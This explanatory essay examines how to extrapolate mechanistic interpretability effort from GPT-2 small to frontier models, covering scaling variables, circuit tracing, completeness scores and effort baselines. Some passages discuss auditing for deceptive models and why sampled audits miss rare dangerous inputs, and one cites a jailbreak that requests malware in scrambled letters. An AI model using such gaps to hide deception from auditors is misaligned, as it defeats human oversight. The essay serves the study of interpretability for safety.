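# Choosing the scaling variable when extrapolating interpretability effort to frontier models

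## What it means to extrapolate interpretability effort

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by reverse engineering its internal parts. Much of its most detailed work concerns small networks such as GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The leading commercial models are probably thousands of times larger (their makers seldom publish the figure), and nobody has fully reverse engineered one. Extrapolating interpretability effort means using the researcher time spent on a small network to estimate how much time the same work would take on a large one. A builder makes a similar estimate when pricing a new house from the cost per square metre of the last one, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on which quantity to use in place of floor area.

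*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides interpretability work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. All three steps depend on what the parts are, and the obvious candidates are those the network's designers built in.

### The anatomy of GPT-2 small

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers it multiplies by and adds to turn input into output. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), about 124 million parameters.

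The network first looks each token up in a table and retrieves a list of 768 numbers, to which it adds a second list that depends on the token's position. The result, one list for each position in the text, is the start of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

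h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the initial list, and each later term is what one block of one layer added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to the answer, or delete one contribution and see what changes. After the last layer the network scores the stream against every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

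Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query from the stream and compares it with keys computed at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a mixture of information from those positions to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The MLP works on each position separately. It uses a matrix to expand the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix to reduce the result to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron, so the 12 layers have 36,864 neurons.

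Even a model's parameter count depends on which weights are included. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) prints a software configuration for GPT-2 small with a total of 84,934,656, which is exactly the number of weights in the attention heads and MLPs. The full count is about 39 million higher, mostly because it includes the table of token vectors, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. Both counts are legitimate, but a ratio that mixes them is off by a factor of nearly 1.5, even before any assumption about effort.

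### Features, superposition and circuits

If every neuron did one identifiable thing, it would be clear how much work interpreting a model takes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) observes that full interpretation would then be as tractable as characterizing all the neurons and their connections. But most neurons don't have a single identifiable function. The paper's example is a neuron in an image model that is active for both cats and cars, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads mix roles in the same way.

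Researchers have therefore moved to a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Activations are the values that the network computes on a particular input, such as the 768 numbers in the residual stream. These numbers define a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 768 numbers, and the point's distance along it measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require a causal test, in which pushing the activations along the direction must change the model's behavior in the matching way, because otherwise the direction may only correlate with the feature.

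Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a high-dimensional space contains many nearly perpendicular directions; Bereska and Gavves note that their number grows exponentially with the dimension. The features interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks, including one that had to pass ten features through five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was present 4% of the time or less, each feature occupied a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can end up with mixed meanings even when there are enough of them for each feature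 to have its own.

The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, then tries to reconstruct the original from the nonzero entries. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training, so an SAE does not by itself show how many features a model has.

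A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in GPT-2 small comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how the model finishes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". The circuit explains that behavior but not the rest of the model.

### Why anyone wants the whole list

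Explaining one behavior is often enough for science, but the case for explaining everything comes from safety. In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals, Chris Olah divided the possible failures of neural networks into known and unknown safety problems, and asked for reverse engineering that would let auditors catch problems they had not anticipated. Behavioral tests are of limited use for finding such problems, because someone has to think of each test first.

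In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that safety calls for claims that a model will never do something, such as lie, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a set of inputs. A complete set of features might offer a way to make such claims, since checking every feature would, in some sense, cover all of the model's behavior. Researchers use the term enumerative safety for this hope of listing everything the model represents and checking that nothing dangerous is there. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

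Nobody could list all of a model's internal states, so the list has to be one of features, which could be finished even if it ran to several million entries. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that the space of a model's internal states grows exponentially with its size, and that they saw no way to search it unless it splits into independent components. Even if each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream could take only two values, there would be about 10^231 combinations at a single position.

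Such a list may not exist. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts the weaker claims about features as probably true but rejects the strong claim that a network's activity consists entirely of discrete features and the directions that represent them. If this criticism is right, a reviewer could approve every item on the list and still miss something the list left out. The effort estimate would also be less reliable, because it would be based on a list that does not cover the whole model.

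Enumerative safety is also a reason to try to find every feature. Someone who wants to steer a model, or to monitor it for one kind of misbehavior, can stop when the tool works. But an auditor who stops at 90% of the features can say only that those features looked harmless. Barez and colleagues ask for this kind of wording, in which auditors report that they found no deception circuit among the components they examined, and never that none exists.

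In late 2026 the field is far from a complete list for any large model. According to the same survey, SAEs now extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters, and language models draft the descriptions because reading features by hand is impractical at that scale. Many of the extracted features may have no causal role. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Training cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLPs' computation, can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model of 9 billion parameters. The field has no agreed benchmarks and is split between a "pragmatic" camp that works on tasks directly useful for safety and an "ambitious" camp that still wants full understanding. Even very small networks have been hard to explain completely. Three research teams, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, explained how networks trained on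 the operations of mathematical groups work, and each later team found the earlier explanations incomplete.

### The formula

The extrapolation itself takes one line:

effort on the large model = baseline effort × (variable in the large model ÷ variable in the small model)^(effort exponent)

The baseline effort is the researcher-time spent on the small model, in researcher-years of 2,000 hours. The scaling variable is the quantity that effort is assumed to grow with: parameters, features, behaviors, or depth. The effort exponent sets how steeply effort grows. Doubling the scaling variable doubles the effort if the exponent is 1, quadruples it if the exponent is 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if the exponent is 0.5.

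Suppose that a complete account of GPT-2 small took 10 researcher-years (a round number chosen for the arithmetic) and that the exponent is 1. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters and 5 times as many layers would have 124 billion parameters in 60 layers. The number of parameters per layer grows approximately with the square of the width, so the larger model would be about 14 times as wide and have about 71 times as many neurons, or 2.6 million.

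| Scaling variable | Ratio, large to small | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,000 | 10,000 researcher-years |
| Neurons | 71 | 710 researcher-years |
| Layers | 5 | 50 researcher-years |

Every row uses the same two models and the same baseline, so the 200-fold spread in the estimates comes entirely from the choice of scaling variable. The lowest estimate is a decade of work for a small team, and the highest is a decade of work for 1,000 people. At a trillion parameters, the parameter ratio is about 8,000, and the spread can widen further.

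The choice of scaling variable matters little when extrapolating to a model only a few times larger. GPT-2 medium, the next model up in the family, has about 353 million parameters and 24 layers, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. Scaling by parameters multiplies the baseline by 2.8 and scaling by layers doubles it, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. An accurate estimate for GPT-2 medium would therefore be little evidence about which variable to trust at 124 billion parameters.

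A wrong exponent can distort the estimate as much as a wrong variable. With parameters as the variable, an exponent of 0.5 turns the 10,000 researcher-years into about 320, and an exponent of 1.5 turns them into about 320,000. There are reasons to expect an exponent either below or above 1. Olah hopes that features form families, such as one neuron for each pairing of a word with a language, so that a researcher who understands the pattern need not study every member. He also thinks it likely that some features recur from one network to the next, so part of the work on the small model would carry over. Both would pull the exponent below 1. Interactions between parts would raise it, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts.

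Changing the exponent can also offset a change of variable. An exponent of about 4.3 on the number of layers gives the same 1,000-fold increase as an exponent of 1 on the number of parameters. Someone with data on only two models therefore cannot tell whether the variable or the exponent is wrong, and an estimate that names only its variable leaves out part of its assumption.

Few estimates of this kind have been published, and most are back-of-envelope figures rather than the results of a study. Most of the uncertainty is in the inputs to the multiplication, starting with "the same work", which has to mean the same thing for both models in the ratio. The 10 researcher-years above were for a complete account of GPT-2 small, but researchers have so far explained only particular behaviors of that model.

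## Deciding what counts as finished: one prompt, one behavior or the whole model

A researcher can set out to explain a single output, a single behavior or an entire network, and these tasks differ greatly in size. A per-input explanation describes how the model produced its output on one prompt. A behavior explanation covers one identifiable thing the model does across many inputs, such as GPT-2 small choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. A whole-model explanation has to hold for every input the network could receive.

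We have to decide what counts as finished before choosing a scaling variable, because the work grows with something different in each case. People choose how many prompts they want explained, and that number has no fixed relation to the model's size. The number of behaviors presumably rises as models become more capable. The work of explaining a whole model depends on how many parts the network has and how they interact.

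| Unit | Inputs covered | The work is finished when | The total grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | One | The main steps behind one output are known and tested | Number of prompts |
| One behavior | A defined family | A circuit accounts for the behavior across the family | Number of behaviors |
| Whole model | All | Every part and interaction is accounted for | Parameters, features or interactions |

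An estimate goes wrong when its baseline and its target use different units. Suppose a researcher needs half a year to explain one behavior of GPT-2 small, such as picking the right name (the figure is invented; the next section covers the hours people have actually spent). Multiplying by a 1,000-fold parameter ratio gives 500 researcher-years, but it is unclear what that effort would achieve. It would not produce a complete account of the larger model, because half a year did not produce a complete account of the smaller one. The figure also looks odd as an estimate for explaining the same behavior in the larger model, since the circuit that picks the name need not grow 1,000-fold with the rest of the model.

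### Explaining one prompt with circuit tracing

The per-input unit is a good place to start because Anthropic's interpretability team has published a detailed method and rough figures for the human time it takes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer research model. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

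The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, switches on if its reading passes a threshold, and adds to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

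Here a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, and the matrix W_(k→ℓ) converts them into contributions to layer ℓ. Training penalizes the gap between ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output, and also penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces what the team calls the replacement model, which is a fairly poor copy of the original. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

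They therefore patch the copy separately for each prompt they study. They correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt and copy the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and normalization factors from the original model's run. The patched copy, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

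With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

The factor a_s is the activity of the source feature s. The weight w_(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to the target t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions arriving at it. An attribution graph shows all of these contributions, and its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections (called error nodes) and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher tracing the computation backwards can't continue past one.

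Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through intermediate steps. The default settings keep about 10% of the nodes and about one in 500 edges, which reduces the behavior explained by roughly 20%. The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A researcher then reads the graph and labels each important feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. The researcher also groups features that play the same role on this prompt, such as several that respond to the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, and they generally trusted human labels more than automatic ones.

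When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin", as well as a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". To check the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

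### The price of a million prompts

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. In a summary on its website, Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. These figures are the team's impressions of its own work, and the one-to-two-hour figure applies only when the method succeeds. The team got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, a share it described as hard to quantify, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later replicated and extended the method.

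At two hours a prompt, a million prompts take 2 million hours, or 1,000 researcher-years. With a success rate of one in four, that effort would yield about 250,000 satisfying explanations. A million explanations would take 4 million attempts and 4,000 researcher-years, if a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. But the method tends to fail on particular kinds of computation, so sampling more prompts would leave the same kinds unexplained.

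The time required also depends on the length of the answer, since each graph explains the choice of a single output token. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer separately would take 2,000 hours, or one researcher-year. The true figure would be lower because many tokens are easy to predict and neighboring tokens share much of their computation, but graphs also grow with the length of the prompt. Anthropic expects to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to understand reasoning that runs to thousands of words.

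This arithmetic doesn't include the size of the model. A larger model might well produce graphs that are harder to read, but the published numbers don't measure that. The largest Haiku transcoder had 235 active features per token and the largest one for the 18-layer model had 88, but the researchers tuned feature sparsity, so the difference partly reflects their settings. Training the transcoder takes separate machine time, but researchers do it once per model and use the result for all the prompts they study.

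### Why the prompts do not add up to the model

A million finished graphs would still leave most of the network unexplained, partly because each graph takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which an attention head picked out that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads back to the letter of the correct option but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

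By default, graphs also contain only active features, although a feature that has been switched off can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find out what turned the "can't answer" features off, which means first picking them out from tens of millions of inactive features.

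Combining the graphs is also difficult, because two graphs can show the same mechanism without sharing a feature. A person then has to notice the match. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided the concept among several narrower features.

Rare inputs are the most serious gap for safety. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10 million, a random sample of a million prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if all million turned out harmless, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow up to 3,000 cases in a billion prompts. Attackers also look for bad inputs deliberately. One jailbreak in *Circuit Tracing* asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, and almost all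 of the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder probably does worst on the unusual inputs that auditors most need to understand.

### What reading the weights would add

The obvious alternative is to study the connections between features directly, without any prompt. A transcoder makes this possible. Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight between a source feature s and a later feature t:

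V_st = (sum of s's output vectors over the layers between s and t) · (t's input vector)

The dot product measures how well what s writes matches what t reads, so V_st is the same for every input. In principle, a table of these weights would be a wiring diagram of the replacement model and cover prompts nobody has tried.

In practice the table is full of spurious entries, because millions of features share the same residual stream and nearly all of them overlap a little. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that never affects anything. The researchers call this interference. One of their remedies is to multiply each weight by a statistic that measures how strongly the source feature is active when the target is:

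adjusted weight = V_st × average(a_s × a_t) ÷ average(a_t)

This made the strongest connections of an example feature much easier to interpret. But the averages come from a sample of text, so rare inputs are again a problem. If two features never fire together in the sample, their adjusted weight is zero, even if an unusual prompt would activate both. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly, because two features are seldom active together if one reliably suppresses the other.

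The other remedy is to restrict the study to a small domain, and addition is the best example. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Most connections among the remaining features made sense. For example, features that recognize a final 6 plus a final 9 feed features for results that end in 5.

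This is a behavior explanation, and it works so well because the researchers could list every input in the family. Even so, they had mislabeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5 when working from example texts alone. They expect such errors to be much worse for vaguer concepts such as degrees of refusal, where nobody can write out all the cases.

Outside such domains, the team found most global connections hard to understand. The virtual weights also omit influence that passes through attention heads, and accounting for it would require explaining where each head attends. The paper calls globally valid units and connections the North Star of circuit research and acknowledges that its own graphs are valid only locally.

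### What formal proof covers so far

Sampling can never cover all inputs, since GPT-2 small's vocabulary allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Formal verification tries to avoid this problem by proving that a property holds for every point in a region without checking each point.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They started with an attack that needs no proof, rewriting sentences without changing the meaning much and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two lists. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the index for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder averaged 0.37, so about 11 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. When a language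 model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.13, or about 5 of 20. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, with an index of 0.79 for a single synonym.

Their proofs concern faithfulness, meaning how closely the stand-in matches the model's own computation. For a transcoder at layer k, they call the stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a set H if every activation h in H satisfies

‖MLP_k(h) − TC_k(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ

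No coordinate of the transcoder's output may differ from the MLP's by more than δ. For a sparse autoencoder, the same limit applies to the difference between h and its reconstruction. A verifier finds a δ that provably suffices, and attacks find actual errors, which set a minimum for δ. On GPT-2, the proven bound for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that the rewritten sentences caused in the model's residual stream. The gap between the bound and these changes widened in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so a weak verifier was not the only cause.

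Ladner and Althoff reduced the gap. Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 sparse autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably survived the rewriting. Some of that instability comes from the model, since swapping in a single synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These results apply only to the neighborhood of one sentence, one layer at a time. The verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so the researchers drew a new region at each layer around the activations that the rewritten sentences produced, instead of following one region through the network. A guarantee for the whole model would have to cover all layers together and every region of inputs. The attacks already reveal a problem with the per-input unit. Nobody can safely assume that an explanation of one sentence also covers its paraphrases,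 so an auditor can't reduce the million prompts by treating similar ones as duplicates.

### Scoring how much an explanation covers

Any unit of work also needs a standard of completeness, which affects how much effort the work takes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four sizes and computed a completeness score for each, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes a person can inspect.

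| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Raising completeness from 0.58 to 0.70 takes 28 more nodes. The next 13 points take 82, and the last 4 take 99. If reading time is proportional to the number of nodes, each point in the last step takes about ten times as long as each point in the first. This is a single prompt, but an effort estimate that doesn't state its completeness standard could easily be off by a similar factor.

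For explanations meant to hold across many inputs, researchers often use the share of performance recovered. They replace a part of the model with whatever the explanation predicts the part would do, then measure the loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that really came next:

share recovered = (loss without the part − loss with the explanation) ÷ (loss without the part − loss of the original model)

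Removing the part usually means replacing its output with its average. If that raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, and using the explanation in its place lowers the loss to 3.1, the explanation recovers 80% of the difference.

Well-known results score lower than many readers would expect. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, discusses an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. One participant called the explanation of this head the best current example of explaining a component on all kinds of text. It recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. For induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, the participants estimated that a program doing strict induction would recover only 10–20%.

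The main dispute in the dialogue is how high the score has to be. The skeptics argued that ordinary percentages are misleading because simple knowledge of language accounts for most of a model's performance. Measured against a badly damaged model, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score 90% without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. By a rough calculation that the skeptics wanted to double-check, an explanation that scored below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. They thought the score needed to be about 99%.

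If the 98% figure is accurate, an explanation that scores 99% covers half of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one that scores 99.9% covers 95% of it. The required score should also rise with each stronger model, because the part that matters most becomes a smaller share of the total. An extrapolation that holds the score at 77% for both GPT-2 small and a frontier model therefore requires less understanding of the frontier model than it seems to.

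The more optimistic side doubted that 99% was necessary or even attainable. Models may consist largely of simple heuristics that interact in messy ways, and some of the measured loss may come from the test itself, because replacing one part gives the others activations that did not occur in training. Stronger models may also outperform weaker ones on only a limited number of cases, which researchers could study directly. But the same side was pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it would need something like 99.9%.

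### Whether anyone should aim for the whole model

By July 2025, Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had moved further from the goal of full understanding. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people should not expect any field of safety to provide certainty that a model is not deceptive. He still thought a moderately reliable way to detect deception would be very valuable as one safeguard among several. Wiblin put it more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead" and that recognizing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help. Wiblin also objected, as an auditor would, that the deception could be in the part nobody understands.

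The work on Haiku gives the ambitious side some support. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence of safety. They conclude that these gaps must close before anyone can guarantee that a powerful model is under control, and they think work on the method's known limitations can close them. Ameisen and colleagues expect more behavior to become legible through better replacement models and a proper treatment of attention, or through a quite different way of dividing up the network.

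How far the gaps can close depends on what causes the unexplained remainder. If the cause is mainly superposition and imperfect tools, better tools should shrink the remainder, and explaining the whole model would take a large but finite amount of effort. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the skeptical side called this hope coherent but objected that it needs its own argument, separate from the claim that current results look promising.

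If the remainder is instead a mass of small, irregular heuristics, explaining the last few percent could take more effort than everything before them, and no scaling variable would give a useful estimate for the whole model. Someone who shares Nanda's aims can avoid the problem by estimating the effort for particular behaviors or prompts. Enumerative safety doesn't allow this, because it requires explaining the whole model with a score close to 100%, which nobody has yet done even for GPT-2 small.

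## Measuring the effort already spent on a small model

GPT-2 small is the natural starting point for an extrapolation because researchers have published several detailed studies of how it works internally. Nobody appears to have published the total researcher time behind them. The closest figure is an informal guess of ten person-years for a single image classifier. A baseline therefore has to be built from the studies themselves, by listing them, estimating the people and months behind each, adding the effort behind the tools they used, and recording how much of the model each one explained.

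### Four studies of GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and four colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, worked out how the model picks "Ann" to finish "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to", a task they call indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the model's raw scores for the two names, before conversion to probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average and had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

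The team invented path patching to find the responsible heads. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output along one route with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, that route carried information the task needs. Working backward from the output, they found 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "Tom". Name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Ann" and copy it to the output.

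The circuit did well on what the team calls faithfulness. With the average output substituted for every head outside the circuit, the gap fell by only 0.46, so the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's performance. It did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep matching after researchers remove the same heads from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

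F is the average gap, C the circuit, M the model and K the set of removed heads. The difference was small for random choices of K, but it reached 3.09 when the team searched for the worst choices. That is nearly as large as the original gap, so the circuit does not fully explain even this one task. Redundancy is part of the difficulty. Knocking out all the name-mover heads lowered the gap by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, and the team added eight of these backups to the circuit. They did not study the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without them. The reported size of the circuit also varies a little, since the *Interpretability in the Wild* abstract on the conference website gives the number of heads as 28.

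*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with endings above 32. Using path patching from the earlier study, the researchers found a circuit of seven heads and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads pass the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. The circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance. They could not determine conclusively how the MLPs make the comparison, but ten neurons in one MLP together approximate it.

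The same circuit recovered 98.8% and 88.9% of performance on two reworded prompts, one about when something started and ended and one about a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of years until the researchers added another MLP and two more heads. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't, causing GPT-2 small to predict a later year when the sentence gives the end date and asks for the start. One study can therefore explain slightly more than the behavior in its title, which makes the share explained harder to record.

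*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one component, an attention head, instead of one task. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. The researchers checked this against the weights for the whole vocabulary. In an idealized setting, the head attended most to the matching word for 95.7% of tokens, and for 84.7% the word it attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. When they deleted everything the head does apart from these two mechanisms, 76.9% of its direct effect on the output remained. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

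The survey by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, is the broadest and least detailed. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer, then calculated what share of each feature comes from each head. One of them read the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads, 1,440 readings in all. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. The survey gives a rough idea of what each head writes to the residual stream, but it does not explain what determines where a head attends, and it leaves out the MLPs.

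### Turning papers into person-months

None of the four papers reports total hours, so every person-month figure below is inferred from author lists, contribution statements and dates. A person-month here is a twelfth of a researcher-year, or about 167 hours, and the figures exclude supervisors' time.

- **Indirect objects: 15 person-months (inferred).** Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, went through the paper with three of its five authors, which suggests that those three did most of the hands-on work. Five months each is a guess, since the paper has no start date.
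- **Greater-than: 5 person-months (inferred).** Hanna and Liu ran the first experiments during a Redwood Research program, and Hanna ran the final ones and drafted the paper while Variengien supervised. The guess is four months for Hanna and one for Liu.
- **Copy suppression: 9 person-months (inferred).** Three people contributed jointly during a summer 2023 training program, and the paper appeared that October. That makes three months each plausible.
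- **Survey of heads: 10 person-months (inferred).** Two core contributors at a guessed five months each, for the whole project. Reading the features was a small part of it. At five minutes a feature, 1,440 features take 120 hours, which is less than a month.

The total is 39 person-months, or 3.25 researcher-years. Any of the four figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Measured hours are rare in interpretability research, but in *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) timed people checking 30 pieces of it, 20 of them produced by AI agents. A person needed 2.2 hours on average to work through a checklist that included rerunning the code. More than 90% of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure. Checking takes little time compared with discovery, but the failure rate suggests that an effort baseline built from published papers leaves out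 some repair work.

| Study | Person-months (inferred) | Main tools | What it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 15 | Path patching, invented for the study | 26 of 144 heads, on one kind of sentence |
| Hanna and colleagues | 5 | Path patching, Redwood's software | 7 heads and 4 MLPs, on one kind of sentence |
| McDougall and colleagues | 9 | Existing methods for reading the model's intermediate predictions | 76.9% of one head's direct effect, on ordinary web text |
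| Kissane and colleagues | 10 | Sparse autoencoders, one per layer | Ten features for every head, without the attention patterns |

Developing the tools may have taken more work than the studies that used them. Kissane and colleagues followed a recipe for sparse autoencoders that Bricken and 24 co-authors published in 2023. If each of those 25 people had spent two months on it (an invented figure), the recipe alone would have taken 50 person-months. That work belongs in the baseline only if a larger model would need a new recipe.

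### Dividing by the share explained

The 39 person-months bought a partial explanation. To turn them into a baseline for the whole of GPT-2 small, someone has to divide by the share of the model that the studies explained:

whole-model baseline = effort spent ÷ share explained

The result is only as accurate as the estimated share of the model that has been explained, which depends on what counts as an explanation. *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. The same circuit makes up only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a word position, because most of its heads matter at only one position in the sentence. Neither figure measures how much of the model people understand, since the 26 heads presumably do other things on other text. By the standard of about 99% that skeptics of the field have proposed, nobody has fully explained even one head,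 so the share is zero and the baseline is undefined.

People usually make this error by leaving out the division, which treats the share as 100%. The error becomes apparent when later work keeps adding to the effort spent on a supposedly finished study. The indirect-object team could only speculate about why some heads push against the right name, and McDougall and colleagues supplied an explanation a year later. The team also left open what signal determines which position the name-mover heads avoid. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that it mainly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Scrambling the names and their positions while preserving that fact kept 93% of the relevant effect, whereas changing only "and" to "alongside" kept 43%.

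Stricter tests can also lower the share after publication. In a discussion below *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the team's companion post, one of the paper's authors reported applying causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. The circuit kept 50% of the original gap when the MLPs could act freely, and 22% under a tighter version of the hypothesis. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence, but using 22% as the share instead of the paper's 87% would make the baseline about four times as high.

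Even if 18% is the correct share of heads explained, dividing the effort so far by 18% assumes that the other 82% will take the same effort per head. If they are harder to explain, the baseline will be too low.

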